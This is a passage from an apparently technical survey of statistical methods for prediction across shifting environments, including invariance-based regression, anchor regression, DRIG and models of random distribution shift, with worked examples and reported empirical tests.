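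For hospitals A and B with γ = 2, the objective is 0.50 at (1, 0) and about 0.52 at the pooled fit. Every fit that uses physiotherapy has an objective of at least 0.51, so EILLS identifies the cause from the same two environments that gave a tie under IRM.

In the three-environment example, using x₁ alone leaves the second input's contribution in the residual. Because the two inputs are independent, this residual is uncorrelated with x₁ in all three environments, so (1, 0) has no penalty. Only the residual's variance changes between environments, and EILLS, unlike ICP, ignores that change. Leaving out the noise variance, the objective is 2.75 at (1, 0) and 0.5(1 + γ) at the pooled fit (1, 1.5), which is the best fit that uses both inputs. EILLS therefore switches from the pooled fit to (1, 0) as γ rises past 4.5, without passing through any intermediate fits.

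An input is spurious if, averaged over the environments, it correlates with the part of the outcome that the invariant predictor leaves unexplained. The method's success depends on an identification condition that, for every subset of inputs containing a spurious one, the best coefficients differ between at least two environments. Fan and colleagues show that no weaker condition is enough for a method that uses only means, variances and covariances. If hospitals A and B had the same physiotherapy policy, the condition would fail and comparing them could not expose the spurious input.

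It can also fail by coincidence. If s is ½ at one hospital and 2 at the other, regressing severity on physiotherapy alone gives a slope of 0.4 at both. That fit has no penalty, and its average error is 0.50, exactly the same as that of (1, 0).

Environments that differ only slightly satisfy the condition but require much more data, because the bound on the estimation error is proportional to γ. In the two-hospital model, the smallest γ that works grows roughly like (s₁ + s₂)²/(s₁ − s₂)², provided that s₁s₂ is not close to 1. This ratio is 1 for policies of 1 and 0, and 81 for policies of 1 and 0.8.

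### How pooling returns

Once the comparison has removed the spurious inputs, the remaining coefficients are the same everywhere, and there is no longer a reason to keep the environments apart. All Kn observations can then estimate the shared coefficients together. In well-behaved problems with d inputs, the distance between the EILLS estimate and the true coefficients is at most of the order

√(d/(nK)) + d/n.

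The first term is the usual rate for a pooled regression on nK observations. The second arises because invariance has to be checked within each environment, which has only n observations. With 10 inputs and five environments of 500 observations each, the two terms are 0.063 and 0.020, ignoring constants. The first stays larger until there are about 50 environments, so up to that point requiring invariance reduces precision only a little.

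Pooling without the comparison converges just as fast, but for hospitals A and B it settles on (0.91, 0.18) instead of (1, 0).

Differences between environments can matter more than the number of observations. Zhang, Shen and Zhang simulated ten inputs, most of them consequences of the outcome, and added environments one at a time. Their Bayesian method improved much less when they added a second environment identical to the first than when they added a third in which every spurious effect had the opposite sign. The method did better with 75 observations in total from all three environments than with 100 from the first two.

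EILLS concerns average outcomes, but a relationship can be stable in one part of the outcome's distribution and unstable in another. Fu and Jiang extend the method to quantiles by replacing squared error with a loss that targets a chosen quantile, such as the median or the 90th percentile. If the noise in the three-environment example has variance 1 and everything is normally distributed, the median outcome given x₁ is x₁ in all three environments. The 90th percentile is x₁ + 2.87 in the first two and x₁ + 1.43 in the third, so the relationship is not invariant at that quantile.

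### What the invariant predictor gives up

Critics of invariance object that it discards useful information. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, illustrate this with a classifier that distinguishes cows from camels. In one set of photographs, 95% of the animals stand on their usual background, grass for cows and sand for camels, and in another 70% do. An invariant classifier ignores the background because its relation to the animal varies between the sets. This is sensible if the pattern might reverse in future photographs, but it wastes information wherever more than half of the animals stand on their usual background.

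In the hospital table, the cause-only fit shows the same loss, with twice the error of the pooled fit at s = 3. In the first two environments of the running example, the fit (1, 0) explains a variance of 1 out of a possible 5. In a new environment with coefficients (1, t), it beats the pooled fit only if t is below 0.75, and it beats the maximin fit (1, 0.5) only if t is below 0.25. Somebody who has seen t take the values 2, 2 and 0.5 needs a specific reason to expect it to be that low.

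The usual reason for using only stable relationships is that an effect that varies might also change sign. If t could lie anywhere between −T and T, the worst regret of (1, b) would be (T + |b|)², which is smallest at b = 0. Dropping the second input is then the cautious choice, but the error of (1, 0) still rises with t². The causal argument for constant error assumes that the outcome responds to its inputs in the same way everywhere, and a change in t alters that response.

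That assumption is the weakest part of the case for invariance in tabular data, where Liu and colleagues found that conditional shift is common. If a missing variable affects both the outcome and the recorded inputs, regression coefficients can vary between environments even when the causal effects do not. ICP and EILLS may then find no invariant set or the wrong one. To address the loss of predictive power, Gu and colleagues propose an estimator with a tuning parameter that moves it gradually from the pooled fit to the causal one.

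### The cost of searching

ICP tests every subset of the inputs, and the exact version of EILLS searches them too. Ten inputs have 1,024 subsets, and 40 have about a trillion. Researchers had long suspected that no algorithm could avoid this kind of search, and Gu and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard. If an algorithm could solve every case in polynomial time, every problem in NP could be solved in polynomial time too, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

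The result holds for two environments, even when all variances and covariances are known exactly. The problem is only to decide whether some subset of inputs has the same non-zero best coefficients in both. Gu and colleagues show how to turn any instance of 3SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, into this problem. A 3SAT formula consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true.

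1. A clause with three different variables is true under seven of the eight ways to set them. For k clauses, create an input for each of these 7k possibilities, plus one extra input.
2. In the first environment the inputs are uncorrelated, and the best coefficient on every selected input is 1.
3. In the second environment, inputs that stand for contradictory settings are correlated. The best coefficients there are all 1 only if the selection contains the extra input and exactly one input per clause, with no contradictions.
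4. An invariant subset therefore exists exactly when the formula can be true.

The problem stays hard even when the data satisfy EILLS's identification condition and at most one non-empty invariant set exists, so the difficulty does not come from having many solutions. It is just as hard to find approximate predictions whose squared distance from an invariant solution is below 1/(20d) of the outcome's total mean square. In sparse regression, by contrast, the lasso quickly finds reasonably good predictions, even though finding the best small subset is NP-hard.

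NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and real data may be much easier. Gu and colleagues show that if the true causes are uncorrelated with each other in every environment, it is enough to regress the outcome on one input at a time and keep the inputs whose slope does not change across environments. This works in the three-environment example, where it takes two regressions per environment. Several newer methods also avoid a full search, either by making stronger assumptions or by accepting that some problems will take too long.

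### Negative weights

Negative-weight DRO, which Wang, Hu, Bühlmann and Guo proposed in 2024, replaces the search over subsets with continuous optimisation. In group DRO, the weights on the environments' errors cannot be negative. Now let each weight fall as low as −γ, while their sum stays at 1. The worst choice of weights puts −γ on every environment except the one with the largest error, and the objective becomes

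largest error + γ × (sum of the gaps between the largest error and each of the others).

A large γ therefore makes the errors more equal across environments. If the noise in the outcome does not change, causal coefficients have equal errors in every environment, so they are a natural solution. The method can also handle hidden variables that affect both inputs and outcome, which ICP and EILLS cannot. But Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb note that it assumes the whole system is linear and that interventions only add something to the inputs, without changing how the inputs depend on other variables.

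The running example violates that assumption. Its errors are equal at b₂ = 1.25, so negative-weight DRO returns (1, 1.25) for every γ. This is the minimax-regret fit from the previous section, and it still relies on the unstable input.

### A Bayesian competition between two roles

Zhang, Shen and Zhang use differences between environments to infer whether each input is a cause or a consequence of the outcome. In their model, a cause has a single coefficient that all environments share, while a consequence depends on the outcome through a separate coefficient in each environment. A sampling algorithm moves between assignments of these roles and estimates how probable each one is given the data, without listing them all.

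The method assumes normal noise and linear relations and, as a further simplification, treats the consequences as unrelated to the causes once the outcome is known. The theorems show that the probability of the correct assignment still approaches 1 as the data grow, provided that the true effects are not too weak and that any direct influence of the causes on the consequences is small compared with the influence of the outcome. The estimated coefficients then converge at a rate that depends on the total number of observations across all environments. The theorems do not bound how long the sampling algorithm takes.

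In one simulation, two inputs were causes of the outcome, eight were consequences and four were irrelevant, with 50 observations per environment. The table shows how many times in 100 runs each method found exactly the two causes. The Bayesian method includes a second step that removes irrelevant inputs. Bayesian invariant prediction is an earlier method that works with the pooled data.

| Method | 2 environments | 4 environments | 6 environments |
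|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian environment invariant regression | 35% | 90% | 95% |
| Bayesian invariant prediction | 3% | 17% | 40% |
| EILLS | 1% | 6% | 7% |
| Pooled Bayesian regression | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Data like these suit the new method because they come from the kind of model it assumes. Even so, with six environments EILLS had a coefficient error of 0.635, slightly worse than the pooled regression's 0.601, so its favourable rate is a poor guide to how it performs with samples of 50. In similar simulations without irrelevant inputs, all the invariance-based methods did much better with 200 observations per environment, while the pooled methods hardly improved.

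### Mixed-integer optimisation

In October 2026, Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb kept the search over subsets but made it more efficient. They score a subset by how much its best coefficients and residual variances differ between environments, then minimise the sum of the pooled error, a multiple of this score and a penalty for each input used. The extra condition on residual variance resolves the coincidence described above. With s = ½ and s = 2, physiotherapy alone gives the same slope at both hospitals but residual variances of 0.8 and 0.2, so it fails this condition.

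The condition requires the outcome noise to have the same distribution in every environment. In the three-environment example, x₁ alone would fail for the same reason as in ICP. Noise levels often differ between hospitals, and the true causes would then fail the condition too.

To search the subsets, the method represents each input by a variable that is 1 if the input is used and 0 otherwise. Allowing fractions between 0 and 1 makes the problem convex, so a solver can handle it quickly. The solution gives a lower bound on what any actual subset could achieve, and the solver discards whole families of subsets whose bound is worse than the best subset found so far. If it stops early, it still gives a bound on how far its answer could be from optimal. The hardness proof still holds, and the running time rose steeply with the number of inputs. A faster heuristic, which adds or removes one input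 at a time, gave almost identical estimates in the tests but cannot guarantee how close they are to optimal.

The same score also gives a less conservative alternative to ICP. For each input, the solver looks for the most invariant subset that excludes it. If even that subset varies too much between environments, the input must be a cause. This takes one optimisation per input instead of one test per subset. In simulations with ten inputs, this method found more true causes than ICP while keeping the rate of false findings below 5%.

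The proven bound on the squared coefficient error is of order (m log d + log K)/n, where m is the largest number of inputs allowed and n is the size of the smallest environment. Unlike the EILLS rate, it does not improve with more environments. The bound is probably too pessimistic, because adding environments of the same size clearly reduced the error in the simulations.

In simulations with ten environments and 500 observations in each, the heuristic recovered the causes more accurately than older methods as the number of inputs grew. But the comparison was partly unfair because one of those methods, EILLS, was too slow to search more than 15 preselected inputs. With 40 or more inputs there were at least 20 causes, so EILLS could not have found them all.

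A test on a physical device is more convincing. In the device, a tunnel, a computer controls a light source and two rotating polarisers, so the true causes of each sensor reading are known. Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb tried to identify which five of 11 inputs cause an infrared reading, using three to ten environments with 1,000 observations each. Given enough environments, the heuristic had the best balance between finding causes and avoiding false ones, and it selected far fewer false causes than EILLS. It did this even though the method assumes linear effects and the polarisers' effects are not linear.

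## Guarding against shifts of limited size

A causal fit has the same error however the inputs shift, but it predicts less accurately than the pooled fit when they shift only a little, as at hospital A in the physiotherapy example. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2019) argue in *Anchor regression* that shifts are seldom arbitrarily large in practice, so full protection against them sacrifices too much accuracy. They treat the pooled fit and the causal fit as two ends of one scale and choose a point between them according to the size of shift they expect.

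### Anchor regression

The method needs an anchor, which is a variable that may influence the inputs and outcome but that they do not influence. Here the anchor is the environment, for example the hospital. For any coefficients b, a patient's residual is the sum of two parts, the average residual at that patient's hospital and the patient's deviation from this average. The two parts are uncorrelated, so their mean squares add up to the ordinary squared error. With all variables centred on their overall means, anchor regression minimises

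mean square of the deviations + γ × mean square of the hospital averages.

If γ = 1, this is the ordinary squared error, which gives the pooled fit. If γ = 0, differences between hospital averages don't matter, as if each hospital had its own intercept. As γ grows, the average residual has to approach zero in every hospital. To compute the fit, one multiplies the hospital averages of all inputs and the outcome by √γ, leaves the deviations as they are, and runs least squares on the result.

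As γ grows, the estimate approaches the instrumental-variable estimate, which economists use when an unrecorded variable affects both an input and the outcome. It uses only the variation in the input that comes from an instrument, a variable that is unrelated to the unrecorded one and affects the outcome only through the input. With two hospitals and one input, the instrumental-variable estimate is the difference between the hospitals' average outcomes divided by the difference between their average inputs.

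### A worked example

Suppose that x is the dose of a drug, y is a blood measurement that the drug raises, and h is an unrecorded condition that raises both:

- x = a + h + noise
- y = x + h + noise

The hospital's prescribing policy a is −1 at one hospital and +1 at the other, which has equally many patients. The condition h and both noise terms have variance 1. The residual y − bx is then

(1 − b)a + (2 − b)h + (1 − b) × (noise in x) + (noise in y).

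Only the first term differs between the hospital averages, so anchor regression minimises

(2 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1 + γ(1 − b)²,

which is smallest at

b = 1 + 1/(2 + γ).

The pooled slope is therefore 1.33, and the slope falls towards the causal value of 1 as γ grows. A separate regression at each hospital gives 1.5 at both. A method that looks for equal slopes across environments would accept this wrong value, since the two regressions differ only in their intercepts, 0.5 and −0.5.

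At a new hospital with policy a, the error is the same expression with a² in place of γ, so anchor regression gives the lowest possible error at a hospital where a² = γ. The error of any fixed b rises with a², so among hospitals with a² up to γ, it is largest where a² = γ. Anchor regression therefore also gives the lowest possible worst-case error over these hospitals.

| Squared shift a² | Pooled (γ = 1) | Anchor (γ = 9) | Causal |
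|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.56 | 1.83 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.67 | 1.84 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 2.56 | 1.91 | 2.00 |
| 25 | 4.33 | 2.04 | 2.00 |

The choice of γ does not have to be exact. With γ = 9, the fit does better than the pooled one when a² exceeds about 2.7, and better than the causal one when a² is below 20 (in general, below 2γ + 2). At a² = 9, the pooled fit is 0.65 worse than the best fit and the causal fit is only 0.09 worse, so switching from the pooled fit to the causal one gives most of the possible improvement in this example.

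Rothenhäusler and colleagues proved the guarantee for any number of inputs and hidden variables. Their theorem assumes that all relations are linear, coefficients are the same in every environment, and environments differ only in the constants added to some variables. The residual is then a linear function of the shift plus independent noise, so their average squares add up as above. With several inputs, the protected shifts form an ellipsoid. Its shape depends on the average squared shifts in the training data, and its width grows with √γ.

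The parameter γ can also be interpreted without a causal model. If the inputs, outcome and anchor are jointly normal, anchor regression minimises a percentile of the errors across values of the anchor, and γ determines which percentile. For the 95th percentile, γ is 3.84.

### Shifts in a hidden variable

An anchor does not have to be a valid instrument. Suppose that the hospitals differ in how common the unrecorded condition is, instead of in their prescribing:

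- h = a + noise
- x = h + noise
- y = x + h + noise

The residual now contains the shift as (2 − b)a. As γ grows, the slope approaches 2, which gives an error of 2 for any a. The causal slope is still 1, but its error is 2 + a², or 11 when a² = 9. Predicting with the drug's true effect would therefore do much worse than the pooled fit, whose error is 2.56. Rothenhäusler and colleagues also found, in a simulation with a shifted hidden variable, that the causal coefficient did worse than both the pooled fit and anchor regression at every size of shift.

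Liu and colleagues traced much of the conditional shift in one comparison of tabular census data to a missing variable. Anchor regression can handle such a variable when its average changes between environments, but it cannot handle a change in the coefficients. In the three-environment example, the inputs and the outcome have mean zero in every environment, so the average residual is also zero in each one for any b. The penalty then has no effect, and anchor regression returns the pooled fit (1, 1.5) for every γ.

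### Shifts in variance

Anchor regression also does not detect when environments differ only in how much their variables vary. Suppose that in the drug example a is instead zero for every patient at the first hospital and varies between patients at the second, with mean 0 and variance 2. The average residual is then the same at both hospitals, so the slope stays at 1.33 whatever γ is.

Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, use these differences in variance too. Their method, distributional robustness via invariant gradients (DRIG), minimises

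error in the reference environment + γ × average excess error over the reference.

The reference is the environment with the smallest error, and the average includes the reference, whose excess error is zero. In the modified example, the first hospital is the reference and the second has an excess error of 2(1 − b)². The average excess is (1 − b)², so the slope is again 1 + 1/(2 + γ). A new hospital where the mean square of a is 9 would have an error of 1.91 with γ = 9, compared with 2.56 for anchor regression.

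The general guarantee covers any new environment whose shifts and noise, measured by their mean squares and products, stay within a limit. The limit is their level in the reference environment plus γ times the average increase over that level in training. When the environments differ only in their averages and one is unshifted, DRIG and anchor regression are the same. With two environments, anchor regression protects against shifts in at most two directions, while DRIG can protect against shifts in all directions if every variable varies more in one environment than the other.

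The guarantee requires a reference environment in which the variables vary least in every direction. This is a natural assumption for an experiment with an untreated control group, but less so for a set of hospitals. Shen and colleagues show that a weaker condition is enough, but the coefficients must still be the same in every environment. The coefficients differ in the three-environment example, so the theorem does not describe what DRIG does there. The second coefficient falls from 1.5 at γ = 1 to 1.25 at γ = 1.5, where DRIG gives the minimax-regret fit again. It stays at 1.25 for larger γ because all three errors are equal and no excess remains to penalise.

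Shen and colleagues tested DRIG on the activity of ten genes in human cells. They trained on 11,485 untreated cells and ten experiments that each disturbed one of these genes, with 100 to 500 cells per experiment. For testing, they took hundreds of experiments that disturbed other genes and used the 50 in which a regression fitted to untreated cells did worst. DRIG's largest error fell as γ increased, levelled off at a γ of about 5, and was generally below that of anchor regression and group DRO. Because of how the test environments were chosen, this is a fair test of performance under large shifts but weak evidence about performance in an ordinary new environment.

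They also predicted heart rates in intensive care, training on 784 patients from four American regions and testing on 67 patients in Boston. DRIG did better than the pooled fit, while anchor regression and group DRO did not. This is weak evidence because the test patients were few and came from one hospital, though DRIG did work without a proper reference environment.

### Penalising unstable inputs

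Gu and colleagues start from the other end of the problem. They wanted to soften the all-or-nothing choice in invariance-based methods, which either keep an input or drop it. The simplest version of their estimator minimises

½ × average squared error + γ × (w₁|b₁| + … + w_d|b_d|).

This is the lasso with a separate weight w_j for each input j. To find w_j, one regresses the outcome on input j alone in each environment, then measures how far the resulting predictions typically are from those of a pooled regression on the same input. An input whose regression is the same in every environment gets a weight of zero.

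In the three-environment example, w₁ = 0. The second input's slopes are 2, 2 and 0.5, compared with a pooled slope of 1.5, so

w₂ = √[(0.25 + 0.25 + 1)/3] ≈ 0.71.

The fit is therefore (1, 1.5 − 0.71γ) until the second coefficient reaches zero at γ ≈ 2.12. As γ increases, the fit matches most of the earlier sections' answers in turn: the pooled fit, the minimax-regret fit (1, 1.25) at γ ≈ 0.35, the maximin fit (1, 0.5) at γ ≈ 1.41, and the invariant fit (1, 0).

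Gu and colleagues proved that each point on this path is a maximin effect over a set of possible environments in which the covariance between input j and the outcome may differ from its pooled value by up to γw_j. At γ = 1, the second covariance can lie anywhere from 0.79 to 2.21, and the fit uses the value nearest zero. The first covariance is fixed at its pooled value, because the estimator protects only against changes in covariances that have already varied.

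The path is guaranteed to end at the causal coefficients only if the causes are uncorrelated. Gu and colleagues relax this condition by computing the weights from larger subsets of inputs, but the computation required rises steeply with subset size, as one would expect for an NP-hard problem. The possible environments all have the same input variances and covariances, so the penalty protects against a different kind of change from the shifted doses in the drug example.

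### Rare, large shifts

Using one γ for all directions can protect against unnecessarily large shifts in some of them when a few environments differ greatly from the rest. *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (Londschien, 2026) gives an example with two inputs. In 90% of the data the first input is shifted by 1 in either direction, and in the other 10% the second input is shifted by 3. The average squared shift is 0.9 for both inputs, since 0.9 × 1² = 0.1 × 3². Covering the rare shifts requires γ = 10, which also guards against shifts of 3 in the first input, although that input never shifted by more than 1.

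Londschien replaces the average of the squared hospital averages with their average over the worst fraction α of the data. With α = 0.1, γ = 1 is enough to cover the rare shifts. If noise levels are equal and γ = 1, the method approaches group DRO as α shrinks. When noise levels differ, the method uses only average residuals, so unlike group DRO, it doesn't give an environment more weight merely because its outcomes are hard to predict.

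He tested it on taxi fares in New York, treating 261 pickup zones as environments. The training data were about six million trips from July 2019, and the test data were 202,790 trips from April 2020, during the pandemic. Lowering α and γ together reduced the average error in the worst tenth of the test data, ranked by zone, while the overall error stayed similar. This held for linear regression, boosted trees and a neural network. He matched the fits on overall error in the test month, so the comparison shows that better combinations of α and γ exist, but not that one could have picked them in 2019. If the shifts form an ellipsoid, the method has no advantage over ordinary anchor regression and its estimates are noisier.

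### Nine intensive-care databases

Londschien and colleagues ran the largest test of anchor regression so far on the intensive-care data described earlier, with the source database as the anchor and 100 to 200 inputs per task. Six databases of mainly adult patients each served once as the target, with the other five as training data. Three more served only as targets because they were unusual. They covered a group of Chicago hospitals, a Chinese children's hospital and a Chinese hospital's patients with suspected infections.

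They fitted both linear models and boosted trees. In their method, anchor boosting, each new tree reduces the anchor objective instead of the plain squared error. In predicting blood creatinine, a marker of kidney function, 24 hours ahead, the boosted version reduced the squared error by about 1% in four databases and about 3% at the children's hospital. The linear version reduced it by about 1% to 3% in three databases, including the children's hospital. In predicting acute kidney injury within 48 hours, a score for detecting rare events improved by about 1% in some databases and 4% at the children's hospital. In other databases and tasks there was little or no gain.

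To judge whether 1% is a lot, Londschien and colleagues asked how many local patients a hospital would need to train an equally good model. In the best cases, including the linear model for the large American database eICU, the anchor penalty roughly doubled that number. At the children's hospital, where outside data helped little, the gain was small by this measure, and labelling 100 local patients would help more than the anchor penalty.

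The reported gains also require a well-chosen γ. Cross-validation that held out one database at a time usually gave a γ between 1 and 4, which Londschien and colleagues consider too small for the three unusual targets.

Anchor regression still helped even though their data violated the theory's assumptions in two ways. It helped when the anchor was a patient's diagnosis codes, which the patient's condition influences because hospitals usually assign them at the end of the stay. The noise levels were also unequal, which the original theorem does not allow. Londschien later proved that equal noise is unnecessary, but the guarantee then applies to a shifted environment with the average noise level of the training data, so the error at a very noisy hospital can still exceed the bound.

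### When the assumptions fail

The linear guarantee does not cover curved relations, for which a larger γ can make predictions worse. Suppose that there is no hidden variable, x is a plus normal noise with variance 1, and y is 0.1x³ plus noise. With a = ±1 in training, the pooled slope is 0.5 and the slope for very large γ is 0.4. At a new hospital with a = 3, the average outcome is 3.6, but the pooled line predicts 1.5 on average and the line for very large γ predicts only 1.2. The predictions of boosted trees stay constant outside the training range, so they cannot grow without bound, but for these models γ has no proven link to the size of the shift.

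Protecting against shifts in one direction can also increase the error under shifts in another. In the original drug example, only prescribing varied between the training hospitals. If a new hospital has a = 0 but its patients have an average h of 3, the error is 5.56 for the pooled fit, 9.27 for anchor regression with γ = 9, and 11 for the causal fit. This reverses the order found under a large shift in prescribing. A larger γ makes the prediction rely less on the dose as a sign of the hidden condition, and here that sign is useful because the hidden condition has shifted.

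*Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2026) combines DRIG with a second penalty to also cover changes in the proportion of patients with high or low predicted values. If the noise is independent of the causal prediction, the average squared error is the same for both groups, so it does not change when a new environment has more patients from one of them. The penalty measures how far a predictor departs from this pattern within each environment. On the gene data that Shen and colleagues used, the combination had the lowest worst-case error in most settings. It is less suitable for outcomes such as hospital costs, where even a correct model tends to make larger errors for patients with high predicted values.

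Knowing how large the coming shift will be may not be enough to choose γ. In the intensive-care data, the best γ for linear models fell by a factor of about ten whenever Londschien and colleagues made the ordinary penalty on large coefficients ten times stronger. They know of no explanation for this dependence, which means that γ can't simply be read as the expected squared shift relative to training. Small environments also change the effective γ, because noise makes average residuals look larger than they are. With ten patients per hospital, a γ of 9 acts like a γ of about 5, and no setting, however large, acts like more than 10.

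## Treating environment differences as random

Invariance-based methods assume that part of the system stays fixed, and worst-case methods prepare for the most harmful environment in some set. Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2025), in *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, argue that many real environments fit neither approach. When several laboratories follow the same protocol, many small, unintended deviations still make their data differ. These deviations affect every part of the distribution, so nothing is exactly invariant, but nobody chose them to make a predictor fail. Jeong and Rothenhäusler call such shifts random and dense, in contrast to sparse shifts, which may be large but change only part of the system.

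### Randomly reweighting one distribution

The model starts from a common distribution of inputs and outcome, which in the basic version is also the target environment's distribution. It divides the possible combinations of inputs and outcome into m cells of equal probability. One cell might contain older patients with severe symptoms and good outcomes. Environment e multiplies the probability of cell j by a random positive factor r_j^e with mean 1 and rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. The factors are independent from one cell to the next, but two environments can have correlated factors in the same cell, as two neighbouring hospitals might.

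Because the cells divide inputs and outcome jointly, the reweighting causes both covariate shift and conditional shift. The average outcome in a group of patients moves by a random amount. The variance of this amount is proportional to the variance of the outcome in that group divided by the group's share of the population. The relation between inputs and outcome therefore changes most for small groups with noisy outcomes.

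Now take any quantity f that one can compute for each patient, such as age or the product of age and blood pressure, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the common distribution. If f_j is its average in cell j, its average in environment e is approximately

(1/m) × Σ_j (r_j^e − 1) f_j.

This is a sum of many small independent terms, so it is roughly normal. Its covariance with the corresponding average in environment g is Cov(r^e, r^g)/m times the mean of the f_j². As the cells become finer, that mean approaches the variance of f, which is 1, so the choice of f no longer matters.

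Jeong and Rothenhäusler's central limit theorem covers all K environments at once. The K gaps between the environments' averages of f and its common average, multiplied by √m, are approximately jointly normal. Their covariance matrix is C times the variance of f, where C_eg = Cov(r^e, r^g). The theorem requires samples large enough for sampling noise to be negligible next to the shifts. The K-by-K matrix C, which has 15 distinct entries for five environments, then describes how every average co-varies across environments, including the averages of products of inputs and outcome from which least squares computes its coefficients.

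### From the matrix to weights

Give environment e a weight w_e, with weights that sum to 1, and choose the coefficients that minimise the weighted sum of the environments' average errors. The ordinary pooled fit is the special case in which the weights are proportional to sample size. For a correct linear model with d inputs and noise variance σ², the theorem implies an expected regret in the target of

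(dσ²/m) × Σ_e Σ_g w_e w_g C_eg.

A separate fit to n labelled patients from the target has an expected regret of about dσ²/n. The weighted sources are therefore as useful as n labelled target patients when n equals m divided by the double sum.

The diagonal entry C_ee measures how far environment e is from the target, and the off-diagonal entry C_eg measures how much of that deviation e shares with environment g. Averaging cancels independent deviations but not shared ones. If all deviations are independent and equally large, equal weights are best, and the model reduces to the independent random-coefficient model used earlier to compare separate and pooled fits.

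Suppose instead there are three hospitals, each with C_ee = 1, and m = 100. Hospitals 1 and 2 are near duplicates, with a covariance of 0.9, and hospital 3 is independent of both. Hospitals 1 and 2 have 10,000 patients each, and hospital 3 has 1,000.

| Weighting | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | Double sum | Worth in target patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By number of patients | 0.476 | 0.476 | 0.048 | 0.86 | 116 |
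| Equal | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.53 | 188 |
| Best | 0.256 | 0.256 | 0.487 | 0.49 | 205 |

The smallest hospital gets almost half the weight because it is the only one whose deviation doesn't repeat another hospital's. Its best weight would be lower if it were further from the target, for example 0.19 with C₃₃ = 4.

Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2025), in *Data quality or data quantity?*, extended the theorem to samples small enough for sampling noise to matter. The noise adds m/n_e to each diagonal entry, which in the example lowers the third hospital's best weight only from 0.49 to 0.46. Zhang and Rothenhäusler also showed that adding a source multiplies the regret by one minus a squared partial correlation, which they call the data usefulness coefficient. If we already have hospitals 1 and 3, adding hospital 2 reduces the regret by only 2.6%, whereas adding another independent hospital at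 the same distance from the target reduces it by a third. If there is no shift, the coefficient depends only on sample sizes.

In practice, the inputs are enough to estimate the weights even though C is unknown and the target's outcomes are missing, because the same matrix applies to every average. One chooses L test quantities, such as the average of each input, and finds the weights that bring the weighted source averages closest to the target's. This is a least-squares regression with one row per test quantity and one column per environment. Jeong and Rothenhäusler proved that the usual t-tests for its coefficients, with L − K + 1 degrees of freedom, remain valid when the test quantities are uncorrelated.

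### Gene expression and incomes

The gene-expression data that motivated the model come from 450 donors and 44 tissues, and each tissue counts as one environment. Jeong and Rothenhäusler drew 1,000 random pairs of genes and computed the standardised covariance of each pair's activity in each tissue. If one matrix governs all averages, plotting these values for one tissue against those for another should give a cloud of points around a straight line, close to the line for related tissues and widely scattered for unrelated ones. Among the five tissues they plotted, a straight line explained 71% of the variation for one pair and 2% for another. Jeong and Rothenhäusler know of no earlier model of distribution shift that implies this pattern.

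They then took the brain's cortex as the target and estimated weights for four other tissues. The frontal cortex got 0.78, the cerebellum 0.17, and two kinds of fat tissue 0.05 and 0.00. Compared with equal weights, these weights halved the squared gap between the sources' averages and the target's. The ranking makes biological sense, and the remaining gaps looked normally distributed, as the model requires. However, this test measures how well the weights reproduce averages, not how well a regression predicts. Some of the correlation may arise because the tissues come from overlapping sets of donors.

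The second test did involve prediction. Jeong and Rothenhäusler trained boosted trees on census records to predict the logarithm of income, starting with data from California and then adding more and more from Puerto Rico. They compared three ways of weighting the records:

- equal weights for everyone
- a separate weight for each person, based on how common people with the same inputs are in the target state
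- one weight for California and one for Puerto Rico, chosen to match the target's shares of about 500 occupations

When the target was Texas, adding a little Puerto Rican data reduced the error under all three schemes. As more was added, the error rose again under the first two but stayed low under the third. When the target was Washington, Puerto Rican data increased the error from the start under the first two schemes, while the third gave the data a weight near zero. Other target states resembled one of these two cases.

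Texas is the more informative case, because a model trained on California alone would also have avoided the damage in Washington. The test shows that the mix of occupations was enough to tell which source resembled the target. The results do not show that the shift was random, since Liu and colleagues identified a large and systematic difference in English proficiency between California and Puerto Rico.

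Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) provide more direct evidence in *Beyond Reweighting*. They analysed 680 studies from two projects in which 65 sites repeated social-science experiments, and tried to predict the result at one site from the data at another. Prediction intervals that adjusted only for participants' demographics missed the true result too often. But once both kinds of shift were standardised, the conditional shift was often no larger than the covariate shift. Intervals that used the covariate shift to bound the conditional shift were reliable and much shorter than worst-case intervals. This supports the step from inputs to outcomes, at least for sites trying to follow the same protocol.

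### Modelling the environment and averaging it out

Slavutsky and Blei (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, also treat environment differences as random, but include them in the regression itself. In their model, the average outcome in environment e is f(x) + γ_e, where a neural network learns f and the intercept γ_e is a normal random draw with mean zero. For a yes-or-no outcome, another function turns this sum into a probability. They estimate f and the variance of the intercepts together by maximum likelihood, averaging over the intercepts' possible values. A new environment's intercept is unknown, so they predict outcomes there by averaging over the same distribution. For a normally distributed outcome, that average is f(x).

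The aim is a low average error over new environments, not a low worst-case error. Slavutsky and Blei object to invariance because it may be unattainable. If hospitals use different criteria to diagnose pneumonia from X-rays, the diagnosis depends on the hospital however one summarises the image. They show that the average error has two parts. No predictor can remove the first, because the inputs don't fully reveal how the environment affects the outcome. The second measures how far the predictor is from the average relation across all environments. With unlimited environments, a flexible pooled fit would also estimate this average relation, so any advantage of their method must come from using a limited number of environments more efficiently.

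The method assumes that new environments come from the same population as the training ones, that environments differ only in their intercepts, and that the intercepts are unrelated to the inputs. The earlier two-hospital example violates the last assumption because the hospital with sicker patients also gives higher doses. With large samples, the method would learn the averaged line, which predicts badly at a third hospital that continues the pattern.

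Slavutsky and Blei compared the method with a pooled fit, IRM and other invariance-based methods, using the same network for all. In a simulation with an additive environment effect, the method's average error was close to the lowest possible. The environment also shifted the inputs in that simulation, which violates the method's assumption, so the low error probably depends on the inputs revealing little about the environment. In a task with coloured digits, where the link between colour and label reversed in some test environments, the method came closest to the best achievable accuracy in every test environment. It also had the highest accuracy on held-out hospitals in Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumour tissue in microscope images.

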